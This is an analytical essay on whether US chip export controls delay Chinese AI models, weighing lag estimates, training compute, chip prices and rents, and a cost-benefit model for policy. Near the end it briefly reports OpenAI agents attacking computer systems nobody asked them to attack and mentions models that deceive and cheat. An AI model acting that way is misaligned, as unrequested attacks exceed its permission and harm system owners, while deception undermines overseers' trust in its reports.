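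The scores are also uncertain. The American frontier has lately gained roughly a point a month on Epoch's index, and the range of plausible scores for K2.6 is about 11 points wide. Much of that uncertainty is shared across models, so the gap between two models is more reliable than either score, but a one- or two-month change in the lag could still be due to error in the scores.

All these measures date a model by its public release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. A Chinese developer that releases its best model immediately will therefore look closer to the frontier than it is.

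Epoch's index and CAISI's tests are the best guides because they cover the widest range of skills. Both show Chinese models about four to eight months behind in 2026, which is within the range of the previous three years. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as close to the best American ones as K3 for another six months.

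### Chinese training runs stalled, then jumped

If chips are limiting Chinese training, Chinese runs should be smaller than American ones and grow more slowly. Both were true up to January 2025, when Epoch AI put growth at 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere, based on the ten largest models at each date. Counting only the largest model gives a smaller difference, 3.1-fold against 4.2-fold.

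For later models there are only individual estimates. Those below are Epoch AI's, except for Kimi K3, where the figure is Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate for pre-training:

| Model | Date | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 |
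| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 24 |

Training compute for leading Chinese models grew only 1.7-fold in the 13 months between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5. (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used more, about 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative.) Kimi K3 then used four times as much as K2.5. From V3 to K3, growth averaged about 3.5-fold a year, close to the old trend. K3 was the first of these models to use more compute than GPT-4, which is more than three years older.

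One would expect a chip shortage to produce a year of almost flat compute. It is harder to explain why the lag did not grow much. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, two points below GPT-5, with about an eleventh of the compute. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's best guess has it, efficiency alone would take nearly 13 months to make up an elevenfold difference, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5.

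Distillation could account for the difference, since it can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills. Moonshot may also have had better methods than most. In *Fortune*'s (2026) account of the K3 launch, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, recalls that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Or the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI also labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and if efficiency improves 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch's range, that would explain most of the difference.

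Chinese developers thus seem to have found partial substitutes for chips. They might still have done better with the substitutes and more chips.

### A steady lag fits every explanation

In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concluded that chip controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". It based this on Chinese models scoring about as well as American ones on standard tests. The newsletter The Substrate argues instead that compute mainly explains China's lag.

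Neither conclusion follows from the lag itself, because the lag does not show where Chinese models would have been with more chips. Without the controls, a developer now seven months behind might have been two months behind, or six and a half. AI Frontiers predicted that larger American clusters might widen the gap within a year or two, which has not clearly happened.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a better argument against the controls, which is that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily tightened the rules. The gap did fall on most measures, though two or three months is at the low end of the 2026 estimates. The fall counts against the view that tighter rules quickly produce a longer lag. However, reasoning models and large-scale distillation arrived in the same years, and either could have hidden the effect of the controls.

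A chip shortage is also likely to show last in flagship models because, as RAND argues, a country with far fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them on one model. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for Rhodium Group, rates the two sides' AI models at parity but finds that the G7 and its partners dominate in chips and cloud computing. That pattern would appear if chips mattered little for models, but also if China had protected its best models at the expense of everything else.

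Three different causes can each produce the average lag of seven months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about seven months behind, by Epoch AI's best guesses, and stays there as long as the ratio holds. A developer that chooses to wait and copy each American release could also be about seven months behind, as could one that cannot make progress without distillation. In all three cases, the lag stays steady because Chinese progress is tied to American progress.

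The explanations also overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country spends ten years catching up on chips and accepts that it may meanwhile lag on compute, "and therefore on models". China would then be following by choice, but the chip shortage would still determine how far behind it was.

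### What each explanation predicts

To separate the explanations, we need evidence on which they disagree. Prices, idle chips, the size of training runs and the response to new rules can all help:

| Evidence | Too few chips | Too little money | Too little access to rivals' outputs | Choice to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices in China | Far above the world price | Near the world price | Near the world price | Near the world price |
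| Rents after the November 2026 rule | Fall abroad, rise in China | Fall abroad, rise little in China | Fall abroad, rise little in China | Fall abroad, rise little in China |
| Idle chips | Few in large, modern clusters | Some, if developers can't afford the rent | Many, while developers wait for data | Many between American releases |
| Size of training runs | Grows after chips arrive | Grows after fundraising | Depends little on new chips | Follows the size of the model copied |
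| Lag after a change in chip rules | Changes about a year later | Changes little | Changes after new safeguards instead | Changes little |

These predictions assume a developer with only one limit and no other use for its chips. A shortage of experienced engineers or finished data would look much like a lack of rivals' outputs, since extra chips would sit idle until the method was ready. Chinese import policy would look like an American restriction, except that prices and lags would respond to decisions in Beijing.

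Lack of money is hard to rule out entirely as a limit. Even Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest only a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. A start-up could pay more than the world price for a few urgently needed chips and still lack the money for a large cluster.

### Prices and rents

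Chinese companies have paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips. The H200 server offered for about $900,000 in October cost about $112,500 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Nvidia charges $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip alone. Developers that were limited only by money, or were willing to wait for American releases, would have had little reason to pay such high premiums.

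The high prices Chinese companies pay for chips are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that the shortage limits training. Companies will also pay extra for chips to serve customers when demand exceeds their capacity. Part of a smuggler's price compensates for the risk of prison, and Beijing's rationing has pushed up the price of H200s.

Comparing how far different chips sell above their normal prices would tell us more. The H20 is poor at training, so if the H200's markup were much larger, buyers would probably want the H200 for training. If the two markups were similar, demand for chips to serve users could explain both.

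Rents could be more useful because the November rule suddenly changed access to chips abroad. Renting one of Nvidia's B300s cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 by a later Tuesday, a 7% fall, according to the index that The Business Times cites. The newspaper also reports that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. A fall of that size is plausible because Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents, and King estimated that at most about nine million were available to them, so data centres risked losing at least a ninth of the demand for those chips.

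The fall may have other causes, though, and existing large rentals can continue until February. It also doesn't show that Chinese developers needed the chips for training. To judge that, we would want to know what happened to rents inside China. If displaced developers bid up rents there while rents fell abroad, they needed the compute and could pay for it. If they gave up the foreign chips and rents in China hardly moved, chips were probably not their tightest limit, or they had run out of money.

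### Shortages and idle chips

AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, which would be surprising if chips were scarce. ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If 80% of that capacity were unused, it would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chips can sit idle during a shortage because a large training run can use them only if they are in the right place and connected. A hundred sites with 500 chips each have 50,000 in total, but none could do a run that needed 10,000 linked chips. In 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described China's H100s as scattered in this way, "a dozen here, a thousand there", and argued that such chips were fit only for small models or inference.

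According to AI Frontiers, many medium-sized data centres were also too unstable to serve AI models at scale, and state-owned telecoms companies, which own much of the capacity, have often managed it very poorly. Some state firms may have bought chips mainly to please the government. The export controls may have encouraged these purchases by persuading Beijing that chips were strategically important, though the evidence for this is weak, according to AI Frontiers.

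Developers do not act as though they could use the idle chips. In February 2026 Moonshot said on social media that it was acutely short of computing resources and appealed for more suppliers, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026). That was nine months before the rule on overseas rentals. If a million suitable chips had been sitting unused in China, they would have been much cheaper than smuggled ones.

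So to judge whether chips limit training, we need the idle rate in clusters of at least several thousand recent, well-connected chips, rather than the national rate. If those clusters were often idle while Moonshot and DeepSeek waited for data or for an American release, the case for a chip limit would be much weaker. The 80% figure also predates the 2026 rise in Chinese developers' demand for compute, so the small sites may be busier now.

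### Smaller runs and changes in the rules

A developer short of chips may keep its release date and train a smaller model. Liang Wenfeng's account of how DeepSeek chose its model sizes fits this, as does the year when Moonshot released models every six months but its training runs hardly grew. Moonshot then relied on rented Nvidia chips for K3 and used four times as much compute.

But a richer developer can also afford a larger run, and Moonshot has been raising money as well as looking for chips. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that had the money first and got the chips later, or the reverse. ByteDance comes close to the first case, because it could easily have paid for more than the roughly 10,000 H200s it had received by August 2026. If its next model is much larger and it has not moved compute from elsewhere to train it, the new chips are a likely reason.

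A delivery of chips takes time to affect a company's models. The company needs perhaps two months to install the chips, several more for experiments, two or three for the final run, and another two for post-training and testing. If the whole process takes a year, the October 2023 rules, which ended legal sales of the H800, should have begun to affect models in late 2024. The H200s that arrived last August should do so around the middle of 2027.

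The record since 2023 partly fits that timetable. According to SCSP, the American lead on Epoch's index shrank to 3 points in January 2025 and then grew to 9 by November. If chips were the limit, we would expect the lead to grow one to two years after the H800 ban, as it did. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so almost any later month would have looked worse for China.

The 2025 H20 ban is no better a test. If its effects took a year to appear, they should have shown up between spring and summer 2026, when K3 brought Chinese models closer to the frontier. However, Epoch AI estimates that smuggling replaced the raw computing power the ban removed, so the ban could hardly have slowed training.

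The effects may also be too small to detect. The compute that the controls had withheld by the end of 2025 implies a delay of only one to four months, while the measured lag, from all causes, has varied between four and 14 months. Detecting a two-month change amid that variation would take many more model releases than China has had.

### Comparing developers that rent abroad with those that don't

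The November rule offers a better test because it affects some developers much more than others. Anything that slows all of them equally should drop out if we compare the change in each group's release intervals:

effect of the rule = (change for developers that rent abroad) − (change for the others)

Suppose the time between major models grows from six months to 12 for a developer that rents chips, and from six months to eight for one that doesn't. The rule would then account for four of the renter's six added months, and something that affected both developers, such as slower progress everywhere, would account for the other two.

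New safeguards against distillation complicate this comparison because they took effect at almost the same time and also hit some developers harder than others. Sorting developers by both kinds of exposure helps:

| | In Anthropic's September counts of distillation | Not in those counts |
|---|---|---|
| Uses many chips abroad | Moonshot, Alibaba | ByteDance |
| Trains mainly on chips in China | DeepSeek | Meituan |

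Alibaba belongs in the top row because a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for it at a data centre in Johor, according to a *New York Times* report that The Business Times mentions. Z.ai is harder to place because it has its own Chinese clusters but probably also uses chips abroad.

Of ByteDance and DeepSeek, only ByteDance should slow down after the rule if chips are the main limit, and only DeepSeek should if the main limit is access to American models' outputs. Moonshot would be late in either case, so its delay alone would not show which limit matters more. If only Moonshot and Alibaba were late, that would suggest that losing both chips and outputs does more damage than losing either one, which would be expected if each can partly replace the other. If all five were late, a wider problem such as a shortage of money would be more likely.

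The groups are far from ideal. ByteDance's new H200s may make up for some of the chips it loses abroad. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is well behind the frontier, so the company may be able to improve quickly by copying older work. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, so a long wait for its next model would not be unusual.

### What Kimi K4's date would show

Moonshot is still the developer to watch, because it has released models regularly and has indicated what it expects. Kimi K4 would come out around January 2027 if Moonshot keeps to its usual interval, or around mid-2027 if it loses all its overseas computing.

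A January release of K4 would not show that the rule was harmless, because Moonshot would need to have started pre-training by about October, before the rule existed, and could keep using existing rentals until February. K4's size would be better evidence than its release date. Moonshot planned to make K4 much larger than K3, so a January model no larger than K3 would suggest that the company had kept its schedule by giving up some quality.

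A full-size K4 in January would be more surprising, because Moonshot was still looking for chips in November and so probably did not yet have all the compute it wanted. If it released one anyway, it must have found chips elsewhere or needed fewer than it thought.

A release in mid-2027 would fit the chip explanation but would not prove it. Safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work before the rule took effect. K4's size could also cause a delay, because the 2,000 GB300s that could pre-train K3 in about four months would need 16 months for a model that takes four times the compute. Even without the rule, Moonshot would have had to find and pay for several times as many chips to be ready by January, at a time when chips were expensive everywhere. Part of a six-month delay might therefore have happened anyway.

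A release in March or April would be the hardest to interpret, because the rule might have caused a short delay or Moonshot might have needed a little longer for a bigger model. Interpreting the date would also require independent tests of what K4 could do.

Moonshot's trend before the rule offers a second baseline. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's index around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from 7 November to 22 February. For Z.ai, the central date was 31 December, with a range from 24 October to 21 April. If Moonshot reaches that level only next summer while less exposed developers stay close to their own trends, the case for a chip limit becomes much stronger. But these projections predate most of the new safeguards and are based on few models.

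Leaks and substitutes could also hide the effect. If Moonshot loses 80% of its compute and replaces none of it, it falls about five to eight months behind. If it replaces half of the loss with smuggled chips, small rentals or Chinese processors, the delay shrinks to about two months. So if K4 arrives nearly on time, it could be because Moonshot did not need the lost compute or because it replaced much of it. Distinguishing the two would require knowing which chips K4 was trained on, and a company using banned chips has a strong reason to hide that.

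The table also has only five developers to compare. If chance alone decided which one fell furthest behind its usual schedule, it would be Moonshot a fifth of the time. Even if Moonshot and Alibaba had the two longest delays, chance alone would produce that result a tenth of the time.

The model after K4 should be more informative, because Moonshot will have to do both its experiments and its final run under the new rule. It is unlikely to appear before July 2027, and by then Beijing may have let in more H200s or Huawei may be making more chips.

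## How does the answer change the case for export controls?

US officials and legislators can't wait for Kimi K4 before deciding how strict export controls should be. The rule on overseas data centres is already in force, and Congress is considering more export-control bills. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backs three of them (the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts). Policymakers therefore have to act on an uncertain estimate of whether chips limit Chinese training. How sure they need to be depends on the controls' other benefits and their drawbacks.

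### Expected delay

Let p be the chance that chips are the binding constraint on Chinese training, and d the delay that the controls cause if they are. If chips are not binding, the controls cause no delay, so on average:

expected delay = p × d

Suppose that d is six months. (The numbers in this calculation are illustrations, not estimates.) An official who puts p at 0.3 expects a delay of 1.8 months, and one who puts it at 0.8 expects 4.8 months. In this simple version, Chinese models come out either six months late or on time, and the official has to decide before knowing which.

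To compare the delay with the cost, it helps to measure both in the same unit. Suppose the official would accept everything the controls cost in return for a certain delay of three months. The cost, C, is then three months. The controls may also have benefits that don't depend on delaying a model, such as leaving China with fewer chips to serve users. Call these B and measure them in the same way. The controls are worth having if

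p × d + B > C

and therefore if

p > (C − B) / d

With a cost of three months and no other benefits, p has to be above 3/6, or 50%. Other benefits lower this threshold, and higher costs raise it:

| Other benefits (months of delay) | p needed if the controls cost 3 months | p needed if they cost 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |

Two officials who agree that p is 40% can therefore disagree about the policy. If both put the drawbacks of the controls at three months, the one who sees no other benefits would drop the controls, and the one who values other benefits at a month would keep them. Someone who thought chips had no effect on training dates could still support the controls if the other benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

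The threshold also depends on how much a month's delay is worth. If an official values each month twice as highly, the same costs equal one and a half months of delay instead of three, and the other benefits, measured in months, also halve, so the threshold halves.

The effects of export controls should be estimated separately for each decision. Refusing one more H200 licence in 2026 was expected to cause almost no delay and cost Nvidia almost nothing, because Beijing was already keeping out most of the approved chips. Much more is at stake on both sides in the rule on overseas data centres, since Moonshot alone expects a six-month delay in the worst case.

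The formula treats p and C as separate, but they are probably linked, because Beijing has more reason to retaliate against controls that hurt its developers.

### Fewer chips to serve users

In a RAND commentary, Lennart Heim compares China to a manufacturer with few production lines. He argues that a country's total compute matters more than its best single model, because a model affects an economy or an army only when many copies are running, and each copy needs chips.

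A shortage also cuts use much more than it delays training. If effective compute grows 12- to 50-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had trains a given model seven to 11 months late. But it can run only a tenth as many copies of that model, such as 100,000 AI agents instead of a million, until it finds more chips.

Three Chinese companies have had finished models but too few chips to run them for everyone who wanted them. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions for Kimi K3, DeepSeek first set V4's price high to keep customers away, and Lin Junyang said that daily demand was stretching Alibaba to the limit. Export controls were not the only cause, since chips were scarce in America too, but this evidence is more direct than any available on training dates.

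Two considerations limit how much this should raise B. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and the controls do little to stop companies outside China from running those models on their own chips. Inside China, the government could give the army priority for chips, and the shortage would then fall mostly on shops, factories and hospitals. That would do little for an American official worried about Chinese weapons, and many people would consider slower AI adoption in Chinese hospitals a harm.

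### Fewer frontier developers and fewer experiments

With fewer chips, China can keep fewer companies near the frontier. This could make AI easier to govern. Foreign governments would have fewer developers to watch, an agreement on safety would need fewer signatures, and the remaining companies might feel less pressure to release models early.

But the companies could also pool their chips, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where Beijing gathers most of them into one national effort. Such a project would probably publish less than DeepSeek and Moonshot do now, and would be closer to the army. It is hard to say whether five rival companies or one state project would be more dangerous, so this effect could strengthen or weaken the case for export controls.

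Washington can more easily count the lost experiments as a benefit. A developer that gives up experiments can still copy what others have found, but is less likely to find the next important method itself. A country whose developers are in that position can stay a few months behind for years without taking the lead. DeepSeek's R1 is an obvious weak point in this argument, because Liang Wenfeng said the research behind it took very few chips.

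### AI systems that do AI research

Chips matter more as AI systems take over research, because the researchers then run on chips as well. In the earlier example, a developer that lost half its compute lost between 25% and 50% of its research output, depending on σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace chips. That example kept the number of researchers fixed. If the researchers are AI systems, losing half the chips halves both inputs:

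F(K/2, L/2) = ½ F(K, L)

Output then falls by half whatever the value of σ. A company can't make up for missing chips by hiring more people if people no longer do much of the work.

The value of σ still affects how much automation speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's untested estimate is that a thousandfold increase in research labour would speed up research 25-fold. Automated research would make labour abundant and leave experiments scarce, which would give the advantage to the country with more chips.

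Automation could also make the lag grow over time. The formula that converts a chip shortfall into time gives a fixed delay for a fixed shortfall. But if the speed of research is proportional to the number of chips, a country with half as many as the United States progresses half as fast and falls another six months behind each year. Copying and distillation would offset some of this, because both let a follower skip research that others have done.

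There is now some evidence that automation speeds up research. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a sharp acceleration across the industry, beginning in the summer. But METR studied a company with a great deal of compute, so its estimate doesn't show how much a developer with few chips would gain.

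How much this adds to the case for controls depends on when AI can build its own successors without people, and on what happens then. Rhodium Group sees the central question as whether reaching that point gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or has gradual effects. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when China will still be short of chips. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead.

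Forecasts of this kind have slipped before. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei wrote in January 2025 of AI surpassing almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's newer scenarios are set in 2028. The newsletter objects to treating only the next two years as important. If the competition lasts decades, a policy that gains a few months now but later strengthens Chinese chipmakers looks much worse.

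### What the controls cost

Washington refused or had not approved about 2.5 million of the 3.4 million chips that sellers asked to ship to China between December 2025 and May 2026. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, those chips would be worth $76 billion to $101 billion, but sellers would have earned less because the requests probably overlapped and Beijing would have kept most of the chips out.

Nvidia can also sell many of the chips to someone else. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of Huawei's output, notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. As long as that lasts, the controls mainly cost Nvidia the difference between what a Chinese buyer and another buyer would pay. If American demand weakened, the loss would be much larger. The US government loses money too. If Beijing had let in all 879,000 chips that Washington approved, the government's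 25% share would have come to between $6.6 billion and $8.8 billion.

Huang's warning about Chinese self-reliance is harder to quantify. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money and more experience of what customers need. But the memory shortage limits what Huawei can do with extra orders until about 2028, and Beijing favoured Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to license H200s. Much of the push for self-reliance would therefore continue if Washington loosened the controls, so only the additional push the controls cause counts against them.

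Controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China to become self-reliant in chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that robust enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s. Someone who mainly feared Chinese self-reliance could consistently support selling China chips while withholding the machines to make them. They could also support withholding both, if the equipment controls held.

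Retaliation could cost more than the lost sales. *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Beijing was threatening countermeasures two days after Washington announced the rule on overseas data centres. China has effective options. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and weapons, and Washington lifted curbs on chip-design software as part of the deal that restored supplies. A shortage of magnets would hurt American carmakers whether or not the chip controls had delayed any Chinese models.

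Controls can also use up Washington's leverage over Beijing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves China permanently in second place. It recommends that Washington threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual deal. A threat works only while there is something left to cut off, and an offer to relax controls works only if Beijing wants the chips. Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests that older chips would win few concessions, but nobody has tested what it would give for Blackwells.

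The direct cost of enforcement is small by comparison. The AI Futures Project puts the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget at only $200 million and cites a Center for a New American Security recommendation to spend $57 million more on enforcing the controls. The additional $57 million is about the price of 1,400 to 1,900 H200s.

### Who thinks China depends on American chips?

Amodei wants American companies to slow down so that work on safety can keep up with the models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he argues in his September essay that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, a Chinese project passes them. Anything that holds China back therefore lets democracies slow down more.

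Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei urged Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wants tougher action against smugglers and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again proposes both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

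This argument depends on a high p. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". But Anthropic's own representative, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that Chinese developers use distillation to stay close behind and "compensate for their deficit in compute". If distillation can compensate for the deficit, the deficit delays them less.

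Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Building drones takes factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains, many of which China already has and none of which a better model provides by itself. On this view, delaying a model by a few months may not matter much to the military balance, and an official should value each month of delay less.

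Huang, by contrast, sees the same dependence as a reason to keep selling chips to China. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies regard AI that improves itself as a normal step in the technology's development. They would rather keep China buying American compute than push it to build its own. If Chinese developers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, the United States earns money from their progress and could threaten to cut them off.

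Huang's argument about leverage holds only if Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips, because a developer that could train just as well without them would lose nothing if sales stopped. A low p therefore weakens both his argument and Amodei's argument for controls, but not the commercial case for selling. The leverage would also last only if the Chinese government allowed the dependence to continue. Beijing's treatment of the H200s suggests that it would allow some dependence in training, where domestic chips are weakest, and as little as possible elsewhere.

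McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China depends on American chips and is likely to keep doing so. In his view, China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the only real American advantage. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make on its own until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split those chips, each could have built a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest then operating. He also expected Chinese cloud companies to use American chips to compete abroad, where he found no large AI cluster owned and run by a Chinese company.

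McGuire was less successful at predicting Beijing's behavior. He thought its refusal of Nvidia's H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing left about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. This shows that the Chinese government was willing to make developers try to do without the chips, though not that they could.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) ties the case for export controls to whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) or level off for a long time. Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, posed that question in *Foreign Affairs*. If superintelligence were close and needed the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent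 advantage. If progress had levelled off, the controls would gain little, and American companies would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market.

Brookings published this conditional argument in February 2026, when it judged that AI progress had stalled. That judgement now looks wrong, given the acceleration that METR and Amodei describe. The argument still holds, but it now mostly supports the other side. Brookings also cited Z.ai's GLM-5 as proof that Chinese companies could build good models on Chinese chips alone, but Z.ai's later trouble with GLM-5.5 suggests that it still needed Nvidia chips for larger models.

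Chatham House thinks that China's dependence is real but shrinking. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and smuggling supplies some of those still needed, so Chatham House expects developers to get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control instead, because a developer would find it much harder to evade them all at once. Governments would limit the compute available for training powerful models, check who uses such models through the cloud, and restrict which queries users can run and how many.

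Two of those layers have since begun to appear. The November rule restricts large rentals, and American developers have made distillation harder. Chatham House adds that the layers need allies to enforce them, and that Washington's frequent policy changes have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

Both companies in this dispute have a financial reason for their positions. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out when the state-run *Global Times* asked about Amodei's essay. Anthropic also buys a lot of compute, which is cheaper when Chinese companies can't bid for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when he called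 for everyone to slow down. Each company would probably have taken its position for commercial reasons alone, so its support is weak evidence that the position is right.

Nvidia has lost some influence over the outcome. Huang resigned on 12 November over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). The US government was investigating Megaspeed for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. Huang was back by early December. Nanos and colleagues expect American policy to stay strict anyway, and AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) asks whether he will resume his support for sales to China.

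### What a longer lead would buy

A longer American lead makes a catastrophe less likely only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. Amodei has described how this could work since at least early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that export controls could give the United States a lead over China. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making sure that what they built was safe, though he added that the plan might be futile.

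Six months is a quarter of 24. The expected delay in the earlier illustration was 1.8 to 4.8 months. If developers spent a quarter of that on safety work, they would gain about two to five weeks for it. Spending the whole delay that way would leave them no further ahead than before.

Amodei now hopes for more, and believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. Developers could use the time to study why current models deceive and cheat, and outside evaluators could check the models and how companies train them. But the best estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind American ones. If China kept its present pace, American companies that slowed by a year would end up four to eight months behind China.

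Export controls alone could hardly supply the time that safety work is missing. If effective compute grows 12- to 50-fold a year, a compute shortage alone puts a developer a year behind only when it has 1/12 to 1/50 of its rival's compute, and two years behind only when it has 1/144 to 1/2,500. Liang put DeepSeek at 1/20, and even in Rhodium Group's strictest scenario, the United States has only 17 times China's compute in 2030. Automated research could lengthen the lag, but it would also speed up progress in the models that safety work has to keep up with.

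The lead may last longer than this suggests, though, because Chinese developers might not keep their present pace. If American companies released their next models six months later, a developer that depended on distilling them would be delayed too, perhaps by nearly as long. In that case p is low and the controls do little, but the United States can slow down without losing much of its lead. Amodei's limit on caution is tightest if China has its own ideas and enough chips to pursue them.

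If nobody uses the lead to improve safety, the controls reduce catastrophic risk much less. American companies race against one another as well as against China, and a longer Chinese delay doesn't give OpenAI a reason to wait for Google. American companies would build the most dangerous models on the same date and with the same faults, with or without the controls. Amodei was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he reports milder incidents at Anthropic.

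The controls would still delay dangerous models in China. The delay helps if Chinese developers take fewer precautions, as Amodei claims, or if American companies and governments use the time to build defences, such as by fixing security flaws that a capable model could exploit. It helps less if someone steals a finished American model, because the thief gets the capability without having to train a model.

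A large lead could also affect how Beijing behaves. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Bauschard worries that a large lead could instead provoke China. He cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In early 2025 Amodei gave them some reason to fear a permanent advantage. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his hope that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Chinese leaders who read this are unlikely to believe that the United States wants the lead only to buy time for safety.

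China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The industry analyst Xiang Ligang complained more specifically that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Amodei could answer that China would gain from safer American models too. But China would have to trust American companies to slow down once they were further ahead, and most of what those companies have offered so far is voluntary. His November essay proposes a law that would limit how fast companies can let AI take over AI research, with outside evaluators inside each company to check. Under such a law, American officials could tell how much of any extra lead was going to safety, and Chinese officials would have something to verify.
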